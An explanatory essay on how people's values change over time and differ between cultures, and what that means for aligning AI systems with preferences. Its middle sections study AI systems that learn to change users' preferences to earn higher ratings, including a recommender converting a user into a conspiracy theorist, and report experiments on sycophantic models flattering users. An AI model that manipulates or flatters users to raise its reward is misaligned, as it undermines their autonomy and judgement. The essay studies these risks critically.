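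The participants who finished all five sessions took about 201 hours, or just over eight days. Few people become parents or lose their faith in that time, so the study cannot measure drift over a lifetime. Its rates of changed answers can't be multiplied to estimate that drift either, because noise does not accumulate. A person who wavers around one view for ten years may end up no further from it than after a week. The study is still a useful baseline. If one answer in five to a hard case can change within days, a single changed answer after ten years is weak evidence that the person has changed.

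### How values shift over decades

Several surveys have followed the same people for much longer. Most use four groups of values devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: conservation (security, conformity and tradition), openness to change, self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature).

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They ranked participants by how much importance each person gave to a value, and compared the rankings over time. The average correlation with the first ranking was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve, where 1 would mean that nobody had changed places. Most of the movement therefore appeared within the first year, and the rest came slowly over the next eleven. Much of the early movement is probably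 wavering or imprecise measurement. The average importance people gave to values shifted mostly among the youngest participants and not at all among the oldest.

Slow change is easier to see in averages. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used a German survey of 7,833 people whose average age rose from 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016. Among those without higher education, average scores on a four-point scale fell from 3.00 to 2.57 for openness to change and from 3.21 to 2.86 for self-enhancement, but rose from 3.11 to 3.47 for conservation. Most of the change happened between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties.

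These figures have two weaknesses. Only 22% of the participants gave answers spanning the whole period, and the survey measured conservation by asking about a happy partnership and having children, so part of the rise may reflect people starting families. However, conservation also rose over 18 years among a separate group of highly educated peace activists, who instead rated social order, politeness and respect for tradition.

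Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, returned to the Dutch survey because Leijen and colleagues had included only people who answered every round, and those who drop out may differ. In a sample of 10,860 adults, they again found that individuals' values changed, more so at younger ages. They also describe a three-year study in New Zealand in which older people were more conservative than younger ones, yet individuals became less conservative over time. The direction of change varies between places and between people, so an assistant that expected all its users to become more conservative with age would be wrong about many of them.

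### Predicting one's own change

An assistant could ask its user how she expects to change, but she may not know. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. This held for personality, values and preferences such as a favourite food or hobby. In another test, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a performance next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

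A gap between prediction and memory could mean that people's memories exaggerate past change. *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) objects that the study relied on memories when it needed data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues did have such data for personality, from a separate American survey that tested people twice about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between current and remembered personalities and well below the 0.65 between current and predicted ones. They had no comparable check for values and preferences.

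Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed one group of young adults for a year and another for four months. People underestimated how much they would change, mainly because they didn't expect to get worse. Those whose personality ratings fell over the year dropped by an average of 12 points out of 100, though they had predicted a rise of almost 4.

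However, the underestimate did not appear on the more reliable of the two personality questionnaires. An unreliable questionnaire makes people seem to have changed more than they did, because it counts random differences between two sittings as change. Predicted change is less affected, because a person rates herself now and predicts her future score at the same sitting. Some of the apparent illusion may therefore be measurement noise.

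The gap between remembered and expected change is not universal either. In Guo and Spina's *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019), British students remembered a personality change of 1.75 points over ten years and expected one of 1.05. Chinese students in Macau remembered 1.20 and expected 1.17. The study did not measure actual change, so the similar figures do not show that the Chinese students predicted their futures more accurately.

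In a newer study of what people believe about others, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults how much various characteristics change over life. According to Silicon Canals, the researchers compared the answers with surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and found that the public had underestimated how much personality changes. Researchers still disagree about the size and pattern of the actual changes. An influential 2006 review reported that conscientiousness rises with age, but the psychologist Schimmack could not find this rise in large national surveys. On balance, if a user says she will always want something, that is good evidence of what she wants now but much weaker evidence of what she will want in twenty years.

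### Which self counts

Even a machine that predicted every change correctly would have to decide which preferences to serve. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

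The wife may reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. Parfit thought this way of talking made sense because what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, which can weaken by degrees. But the older man has a case too, because he must live without the land and may have learned something about estates and peasants that the young man did not know. An AI assistant would be in the wife's position if its owner told it at 30 to refuse requests she made at 50. It would first need to find out whether she had learned something or had come to value different things.

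In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul considers choices where people, unlike the Russian, cannot know what they might become. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if nobody can know what it is like without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what the person cares about most. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and the fictional case of becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to have a first child cannot reliably estimate how good it would be for her by imagining it, and having the child may change the preferences by which she would judge it.

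She could instead ask parents how satisfied they are. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has argued that she can treat her future preferences as one more uncertain fact and assign probabilities to them. Paul doubts that this is enough, because a person who lets statistics about others override her own sense of what she wants gives up something important about making the choice herself. Paul suggests that someone facing the choice ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become.

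*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites Paul's work as a reason not to build AI systems that anchor people to their current values, since such systems could prevent the experiences through which values change. This is a reason to take people's later selves into account, but it does not determine how much weight to give them.

### A weighted sum of selves

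Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes what he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution. A person scores each option by the utility it has for each of her past, present and future selves, multiplies each utility by a weight, and adds up the results:

$$V(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o).$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the utility of option *o* to self *i*, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. She then chooses the option with the highest total.

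Suppose the young Russian has two options. Option A, giving away all the land, is worth 8 to him now and 2 to his later self. Option B, giving away half, is worth 4 to him now and 7 later.

| Weight on present self : later self | A (give away all) | B (give away half) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 60 : 40 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 : 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The answer changes from B to A when the weight on the present self passes 5/9, or about 56%. The land, the peasants and each man's wishes are the same in every row, so the change comes only from the weights, and choosing them is a value judgement. Even choosing equal weights assumes that a man's convictions at 25 should count no more than his convictions at 50. The young Russian would reject that view, and the bottom row is close to what he asked of his wife.

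Including a past self can also change which option wins. Suppose he loved the estate as a boy, and would have valued A at 1 and B at 6. With weights of 20% for the boy, 50% for the young man and 30% for the older one, B wins by 5.3 to 4.8. If he leaves out the boy and keeps the other two weights in the same proportion, A wins by about 5.8 to 5.1.

Pettigrew accepts that his formula does not supply the weights, and he holds that rationality allows a wide range of them. He also discusses reasons for choosing some weights over others. A person might give more weight to selves closely connected with her present one, and she might owe something to a past self whose sacrifices now benefit her.

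A critic can reply that this hands the decision back to the present self. If the young Russian sets the weights by his socialist convictions, those convictions count twice, once in his utilities and again in the weights. The designers of a machine acting for him would have to either accept his weights or impose their own.

Others doubt that past selves should count at all. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At 50 he dislikes roller coasters, and it seems absurd that his wish at six should give him any reason to ride one. A defender of Pettigrew can give the boy's wish little or no weight and still give weight to an adult's past commitments, but choosing these weights is another value judgement.

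The formula also assumes that a point of utility means the same to each self. Von Neumann–Morgenstern scales have no natural unit, so the older man's scores could be written as 3 and 10.5 instead of 2 and 7. With weights of 60:40, B would then beat A by 6.6 to 6.0 instead of losing. Pettigrew thinks the selves can usually find a common unit in something they value equally, such as avoiding a particular pain. This seems plausible for gradual change but less so for a religious conversion, after which a person may regard even pain differently.

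In a 2015 reply to Paul, Elizabeth Barnes argued that a woman who does not want children can reasonably refuse to have them, even if she expects that motherhood would make her glad of them, because she may object to that change in herself. This is also a difficulty for Pettigrew's sum of utilities, which counts her future gladness in favour of having children unless she gives that future self no weight.

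The same difficulty arises when hardship shapes preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way *adaptive*. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally a very deprived group. A machine that took such reports at face value would give the least help to people who had learned to expect little.

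But an assistant should not discount every adapted preference. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted too, and she would rightly resent an assistant that treated her new enthusiasm as a symptom. Elster suggested that preferences formed by adaptation tend to reverse when the lost options return, whereas those formed by learning tend not to. The cyclist's app could easily test this by suggesting the reopened canal path on a few fine evenings. If she gladly goes back to it, her claim that she never liked it was probably sour grapes, unless the app's suggestions have taught her to like it.

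## Systems that change the preferences they serve

If the cyclist's app suggests the canal path on enough fine evenings, she may come to like it. An app whose reward is her rating of each ride can score well either by finding rides that suit her or by getting her to like the rides it already offers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a learning system that tries many sequences of suggestions will keep whichever one raises her ratings, even if it works by changing her taste.

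*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries may work better than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. The assistant has to choose between her earlier and later preferences. Parfit's Russian socialist left his wife with a similar choice, but unlike the assistant, she had not helped cause the change.

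### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and a single reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the person can change too. They write θ for her *cognitive state*, which covers whatever in her affects how she rates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The extended model has two new features:

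- A transition rule, $\mathcal{T}(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$, gives the probability that an action changes the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′.
- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, so the same action can score differently depending on which self rates it.

A person in one frame of mind can therefore rate what happens to her in another, much as a sober man can say what he wants his friends to do if he gets drunk. If one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function she could come to have, designers can use it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*.

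The main example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| Score by Bob's altered values | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the designers score each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy content every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, a total of 100*H* − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him the content scores higher over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

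Influence can be the better policy even if the altered Bob is only slightly easier to please. If he scored the content at 11 instead of 100, one point more than the original Bob gains from being left alone, influence would still yield more total reward over any horizon longer than 111 steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second state allows a higher long-run average reward, influence is the best policy over any long enough horizon.

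This way of scoring shows that the system benefited Bob, who has one bad step and many good ones, only if a point means the same to both Bobs. Pettigrew's weighted sum requires the same of a person's successive selves. Both Bobs must also report their values honestly. If the original Bob knew how the designers would use his score, he could report −10,000 to protect himself, but the altered Bob could then raise his own figure in reply, and the scores would never settle.

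### Eight choices of whose values count

Designers could let some other version of the person do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and test each on several small examples. Besides Bob, these include Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he was living as one.

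| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converted | Left alone | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone, but kept a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Pushed into poetry | Can lock in early values or make the person miserable |
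| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have developed without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Gives up on helping him develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no change allowed in how he would have developed | Left alone | Left alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone, but kept a conspiracy theorist if he is one | Pushed into poetry | Misses later harm and makes the system less capable |
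| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Left alone | Left alone | Gives any one self a veto |

A system scored by a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to influence that person, even though it earns nothing merely for making Bob easier to please. Derek initially values a life of poetry, but he can only have that life by becoming someone who hates it. A system that maximises his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there. He then loses 10 at every step by his new values, which the objective does not count. Carroll and colleagues point out that other examples could make this loss arbitrarily large.

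Initial preferences can also trap a person. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function, the system will go on showing him conspiracy content, and it will draw him back if he happens to lose interest. Asking him again every year might not help, since a man whom the system has kept in that state will probably ask to stay in it. Tomašev and colleagues model a gentler version, in which an assistant's picture of its user is a running average of her past values and its influence pulls her towards that picture. Suppose she has moved from 0 to 10 on some scale of values, the picture has only reached 4, and the strength of the pull is 0.1. The assistant then moves her back by 0.6 at the next step. (They are mainly concerned with what such a pull would do to a whole society.)

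Current training methods resemble several rows of the table. A recommender system that learns from clicks is close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is closer to final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Final reward is especially permissive of influence on preferences. Even over a single step, it favours converting Bob by 100 to 10. These matches are loose, and Carroll and colleagues say they depend on simplifying assumptions.

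Their own proposal, ParetoUD, permits a policy π only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

which means that every self the person could become must expect to do at least as well under π as under inaction. Among the permitted policies, the system then picks one that no other permitted policy beats for one self without costing another. None of the other seven objectives guarantees that the system harms no self. But the original Bob vetoes conspiracy content, so the system can only do nothing, and disagreement between selves is common enough that the same could happen in many real settings.

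Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they considered either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their tiny examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. But they also assumed that the system already knew every reward function a person could have, so real designers face a harder problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

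### Shorter planning horizons

Influence is worthwhile in Bob's case only over three steps or more, so a designer might make the system plan less far ahead. This helps in two ways. Some kinds of influence take time. If it takes ten evenings to teach the cyclist to like the canal, an app that optimises fewer than ten rides at a time cannot carry out the whole plan in training. Other kinds can happen immediately but start with a loss, like Bob's first −100, and a short horizon leaves no time to recover it.

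A short horizon makes other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait earns a click immediately, but it disillusions users with the recommendations and makes them less likely to click later. A system that optimises only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon also counts the later clicks it would lose. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon corrects only harm that eventually lowers the reward. No horizon, however long, would stop the system from converting Bob, because he is delighted once converted.

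### Flattery and the ratings it earns

The model predicts that training on people's ratings will favour systems that change how people judge things. The best recent evidence concerns sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading language models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

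In the 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues measured this partly with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other users. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. A Reddit vote is an imperfect moral standard, and choosing only such posts fixed the human rate of approval at zero. However, the models also endorsed harmful actions, such as deceiving someone, in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

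In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. The researchers had made the model flattering for some of them but not for others. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people read a single reply to an invented dilemma, and the differences were larger, at two points and 28%. In both experiments, people trusted the flattering model more, were more willing to use it again and rated its replies about 9% higher.

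Developers who train on such ratings would therefore reward flattery. It is less clear that they would reward changing the user, because people may enjoy agreement and rate it highly whether or not it changes their minds. The experiments found both effects but did not show that one causes the other. Some of the gap in self-judgement may also come from the other model persuading people that they were wrong, since its replies followed the human consensus in the experiment with invented dilemmas. The researchers also measured only how people saw one dispute shortly afterwards, not whether their preferences had changed lastingly.

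Giving the flattering model's replies a neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce their effect on people, and neither did telling people that the replies came from an AI, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The content of the replies may matter more. The flattering model mentioned the other person in the dispute, and that person's point of view, significantly less often than the other model did.

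### Evidence that AI systems shift opinions

An AI system can change people's views without praising them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. They wrote about a public issue while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons as examples. A survey afterwards showed that participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most had not noticed the bias or its effect on them.

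Participants who only read the same suggestions as ordinary text changed their views less, so part of the effect seems to come from including the biased view in one's own writing. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect, which suggests that disclosure may not be enough. The experimenters built the bias in deliberately, so the study shows that an assistant can shift opinions but does not show that ordinary assistants push users in any particular direction.

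Conversation can be persuasive too. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was talking to, was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. They also cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the opposite of what happened to Bob, and the two-month follow-up is stronger evidence of lasting change than a survey given straight after a task.

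People sometimes defer to an AI system even on matters they can see for themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, from December 2024, describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. These were quick perceptual judgements, and participants may not have cared much about them, so the result is weak evidence of how easily an AI system could change somebody's values.

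Research on recommender systems is mostly older and its results are mixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the mix of posts in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. The changes were tiny but detectable in so large a sample. In a later study, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. That study measured the effect of the whole platform, not of its ranking system. Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the ranking itself by showing some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months during the 2020 election campaign. They found that this changed what people saw and how long they spent on the platforms, but had no significant effect on polarisation or the other political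 attitudes they measured.

The null result is a reason to doubt that every ranking system changes its users' politics. It cannot rule out slower changes, or changes in tastes and habits that a survey of political attitudes would miss. None of these experiments shows a system learning on its own that changing people improves its results. They do support the separate claims that AI systems can shift opinions and that people reward at least one kind of influence with higher ratings.

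### Setting limits on influence

A ban on influence would rule out much of what people want from AI. A tutor who leaves a pupil's interests and abilities exactly as they were has failed, and so has a therapist whose patient never thinks differently. Schools and public health campaigns also try to change what people want, usually with public approval. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to govern influence instead of forbidding it. In their scheme, which they call Constructive Alignment, a system still tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions:

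- *Inner coherence*: the system does not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, the person does not regret the course of events by more than a set amount.
- *Bounded influence*: her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention or a human tutor.
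- *Epistemic integrity*: the system does not increase factual error in the beliefs behind her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These conditions use information that the DR-MDP numbers leave out. Carroll and colleagues show why this matters with Diana, who is lying tired on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she scores a nudge at −100, and once she has energy she scores it at 100. All her numbers are the same as Bob's, and her state changes by the same rule. Many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, but no formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

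Epistemic integrity does distinguish Bob from Diana, because conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, while a reminder to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. It would not protect Derek, who has no false belief about poetry, but reflective endorsement might, because he would look back on his new life with regret. Reflective endorsement would not protect Bob, who approves of everything that happened once he has been converted. The conditions therefore work better together than any one would alone.

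Kanwal and Tran's version of bounded influence has some odd consequences. It adds up the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step, and requires the total to stay within a budget. A lasting change of 2 units would exhaust a budget of 100 after 50 steps, while a change of 50 units that disappeared after one step would use only half of it. The rule therefore restricts lasting changes most, including the kind a good teacher hopes to produce. It also compares average preferences, so a system equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions would appear to have no influence.

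Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch and have not tested it on a working system. They leave open how to measure preferences and factual error, how much influence to allow and which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention suits some cases badly, such as addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may do harm. The system again works from an estimate of the well-being it tries to improve, so an incomplete objective could still do damage within the limits. Unlike training on ratings, the scheme makes these choices visible.

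Designers would still need a way to tell legitimate influence from manipulation in a particular case. Accuracy is a promising test because outsiders can often check it, but a system can manipulate someone by stating some truths while leaving out others, as the flattering model did when it ignored the other person in a quarrel. Another common test is whether the person is aware of the influence. Most users of the biased writing assistant would have failed this test, though the warnings suggest that a person can know about an influence and still not resist it.

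Advance consent may be more useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people state preferences about how their own preferences change, which the basic model cannot express directly. Diana could tell the trainer on a good day to nudge her on bad ones, whereas the original Bob would refuse to let anyone turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Consent does not settle every case, since the woman who told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food may sincerely withdraw the instruction later. A reviewer could then check what the assistant had told her in the meantime. Her change of mind would deserve respect if the assistant had given her accurate new information about her illness. But if it had spent months playing down the risks because she rated those conversations highly, her new request would be poor evidence of what she wants.

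## How preferences differ between cultures

An AI trainer that suits Diana might not suit a user in another country, where people may think differently about rest, family duty or what it is acceptable for an outsider to urge them to do. But the best survey evidence suggests that most disagreement lies within countries, so writing one objective per country would probably not be enough.

### What three large surveys found

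The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die whatever it does. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number, age, sex and social status of the people at risk, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

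Respondents worldwide strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points, so about three in four decisions favoured the younger side. The strength of these preferences varied. Awad and colleagues found three clusters among 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France.

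The study is less informative about disagreement within countries. Of the visitors, 492,921 also answered questions about themselves. Age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each changed the preferences by less than 10 percentage points, and none reversed a preference. But people alike in all six respects can still disagree.

The visitors had also selected themselves, and Awad and colleagues accept that the sample probably resembles internet users interested in driverless cars more than it resembles the countries' populations. The dilemmas were artificial too, since visitors knew for certain who would die, which no real car could know. Visitors also had to choose a side, so they could not say that the car should ignore age, as a German government commission had recommended in 2017. Awad and colleagues reply that the results fit findings from better samples. Countries culturally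 closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also gave answers closer to those of the United States on the website (correlation 0.49).

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which avoided self-selection by using a representative sample in each of 76 countries, 80,000 people in total. To measure patience, interviewers offered an imaginary choice between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months. Over five questions, they raised or lowered the later payment to find the amount at which the respondent valued the two equally. The researchers scaled the payments to each country's median income and combined each respondent's answers with her own rating of her patience.

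| Preference | Share of variation between countries | Highest regional average | Lowest regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | US, Canada and Australia, +0.73 | South America, −0.21 |
| Altruism | 12.3% | US, Canada and Australia, +0.26 | Eastern Europe, −0.22 |
| Returning favours | 12.0% | US, Canada and Australia, +0.16 | Sub-Saharan Africa, −0.34 |
| Taking risks | 9.0% | Sub-Saharan Africa, +0.34 | Eastern Europe, −0.12 |
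| Trust | 8.2% | US, Canada and Australia; North Africa and Middle East, both +0.23 | Sub-Saharan Africa, −0.33 |
| Punishing unfairness | 7.0% | South and East Asia, +0.11 | South America, −0.16 |

Even for patience, 86.5% of the variation is among people in the same country. Suppose we pick one person from a country whose average patience is 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean and another from a country whose average is 0.21 below it. If scores in both countries follow bell curves of the same width, the person from the less patient country will be the more patient of the two about 24% of the time.

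Some of the variation within countries must be noise, since individuals waver, which national averages smooth out. But even if half of it were noise, differences between countries would still account for less than a quarter of the real variation in patience. The national differences are still real, as at least 78% of all country pairs differed significantly on each preference. The survey's main weaknesses are that the choices were hypothetical and that some measures rest on few questions, with only one for trust.

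The World Values Survey covers religion, family, politics and morality, using representative samples. Its most recent completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two main dimensions in the answers. One runs from traditional, religious values to secular, rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The survey covers so many subjects that a single figure for the share of variation between countries would mean little.

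Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used these dimensions to study disagreement within countries. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose their preferred answer from several chatbot responses to everyday requests, written to reflect different values. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Each person's position is based on only about seven choices per dimension, so some of this variation is due to chance, but the samples were nationally representative and the pattern agrees with Falk and colleagues' results.

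### Common ground and its limits

These surveys offer some support for the hope of a shared morality. The Moral Machine's three strongest preferences hold worldwide, and participants in nearly every country preferred to spare female characters. Falk and colleagues found that women were less willing than men to take risks in almost all of the 76 countries they surveyed. If most variation is within countries, then most opinions held in one country are also held by some people in other countries.

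Cultures can agree on the direction of a preference but differ in its strength. Nearly everyone would rather save more lives than fewer, but the difficulty comes when that preference conflicts with another. On the Moral Machine, people in individualistic cultures favoured the larger group more strongly, while people in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older members of the community, gave less priority to the young. Programming a self-driving car requires exact weights for these preferences, so agreement on their direction isn't enough.

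### Three ways for one specification to fail

Two countries can share the same principles but rank the same actions differently because they weigh those principles differently. Suppose people in both want a car to save more lives and to give some priority to pedestrians who cross legally. People in the first country count a person crossing illegally as 0.4 of a lawful pedestrian, and people in the second as 0.8. The car must hit either one lawful pedestrian or two people crossing illegally. Those two count as 0.8 in the first country, so the car should save the lawful pedestrian, but as 1.6 in the second, so it should save the two. If a designer averages the weights, each person crossing illegally counts as 0.6, or 1.2 in total, and the car saves the two in both countries, contrary to the first country's preference. These weights are invented, but Awad and colleagues found that participants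 from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

People may also use the same word for different behaviour. A firm might tell its writing assistant to be respectful, and an employee might then ask it for help with a note to a senior colleague whose figures contain an error. In her office, respect means telling him plainly and in private, while in the firm's office abroad it means asking a question that lets him find the error himself. Both offices would approve the instruction, but hers would find the question evasive and the office abroad would find the plain correction rude. A reward model fitted to ratings from either office would learn that office's practice as the meaning of "respectful".

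Survey measures of similar preferences can disagree. The World Values Survey includes a question meant to measure long-term orientation, about whether thrift is an especially important quality for children to learn. Across 60 countries, Falk and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between the answers and their own measure of patience. The two surveys' measures of trust agreed better (0.49), although one question is about whether most people can be trusted and the other is about whether people have only the best intentions.

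The third failure is in the choice of objective. In a variation on the earlier example, a woman choosing between a job abroad and living near an ageing parent knows that she would like the job. She is the eldest child, and her family's custom, which she agrees with, is that the family decides whether the eldest moves away. An assistance game would make her payoff the objective. Russell allows preferences to cover anything about the future, so a defender of this approach can say that she prefers, on the whole, to do her duty. This may predict her choice, but it misdescribes her reason, because she believes that her parent would have a claim on her even if she stopped caring about it. A system that maximised her satisfaction might succeed by weakening her sense of duty, which she would regard as a harm. It would also consult only her about a decision that she thinks belongs to her family.

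Much alignment research overlooks cultural differences in preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a substitute, which risks reducing complex ideas that depend on culture to choices between two options.

### How culture gets into a trained model

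The text a model learns from is the first influence on its values. More than 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2021 in which an early version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because people from different cultures had negotiated the wording. The model had almost none of the later training that shapes current systems, so these results are historical, but they show how training text alone could change the values expressed in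 a summary.

Developers then train the model on people's ratings, but recruiting raters from more countries is not enough to correct the balance. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. Raters can choose only between the answers a model has produced, so if all of these are secular, a devout rater cannot show that she would prefer a religious one. When the researchers had models produce four answers to each prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that reflected survival values.

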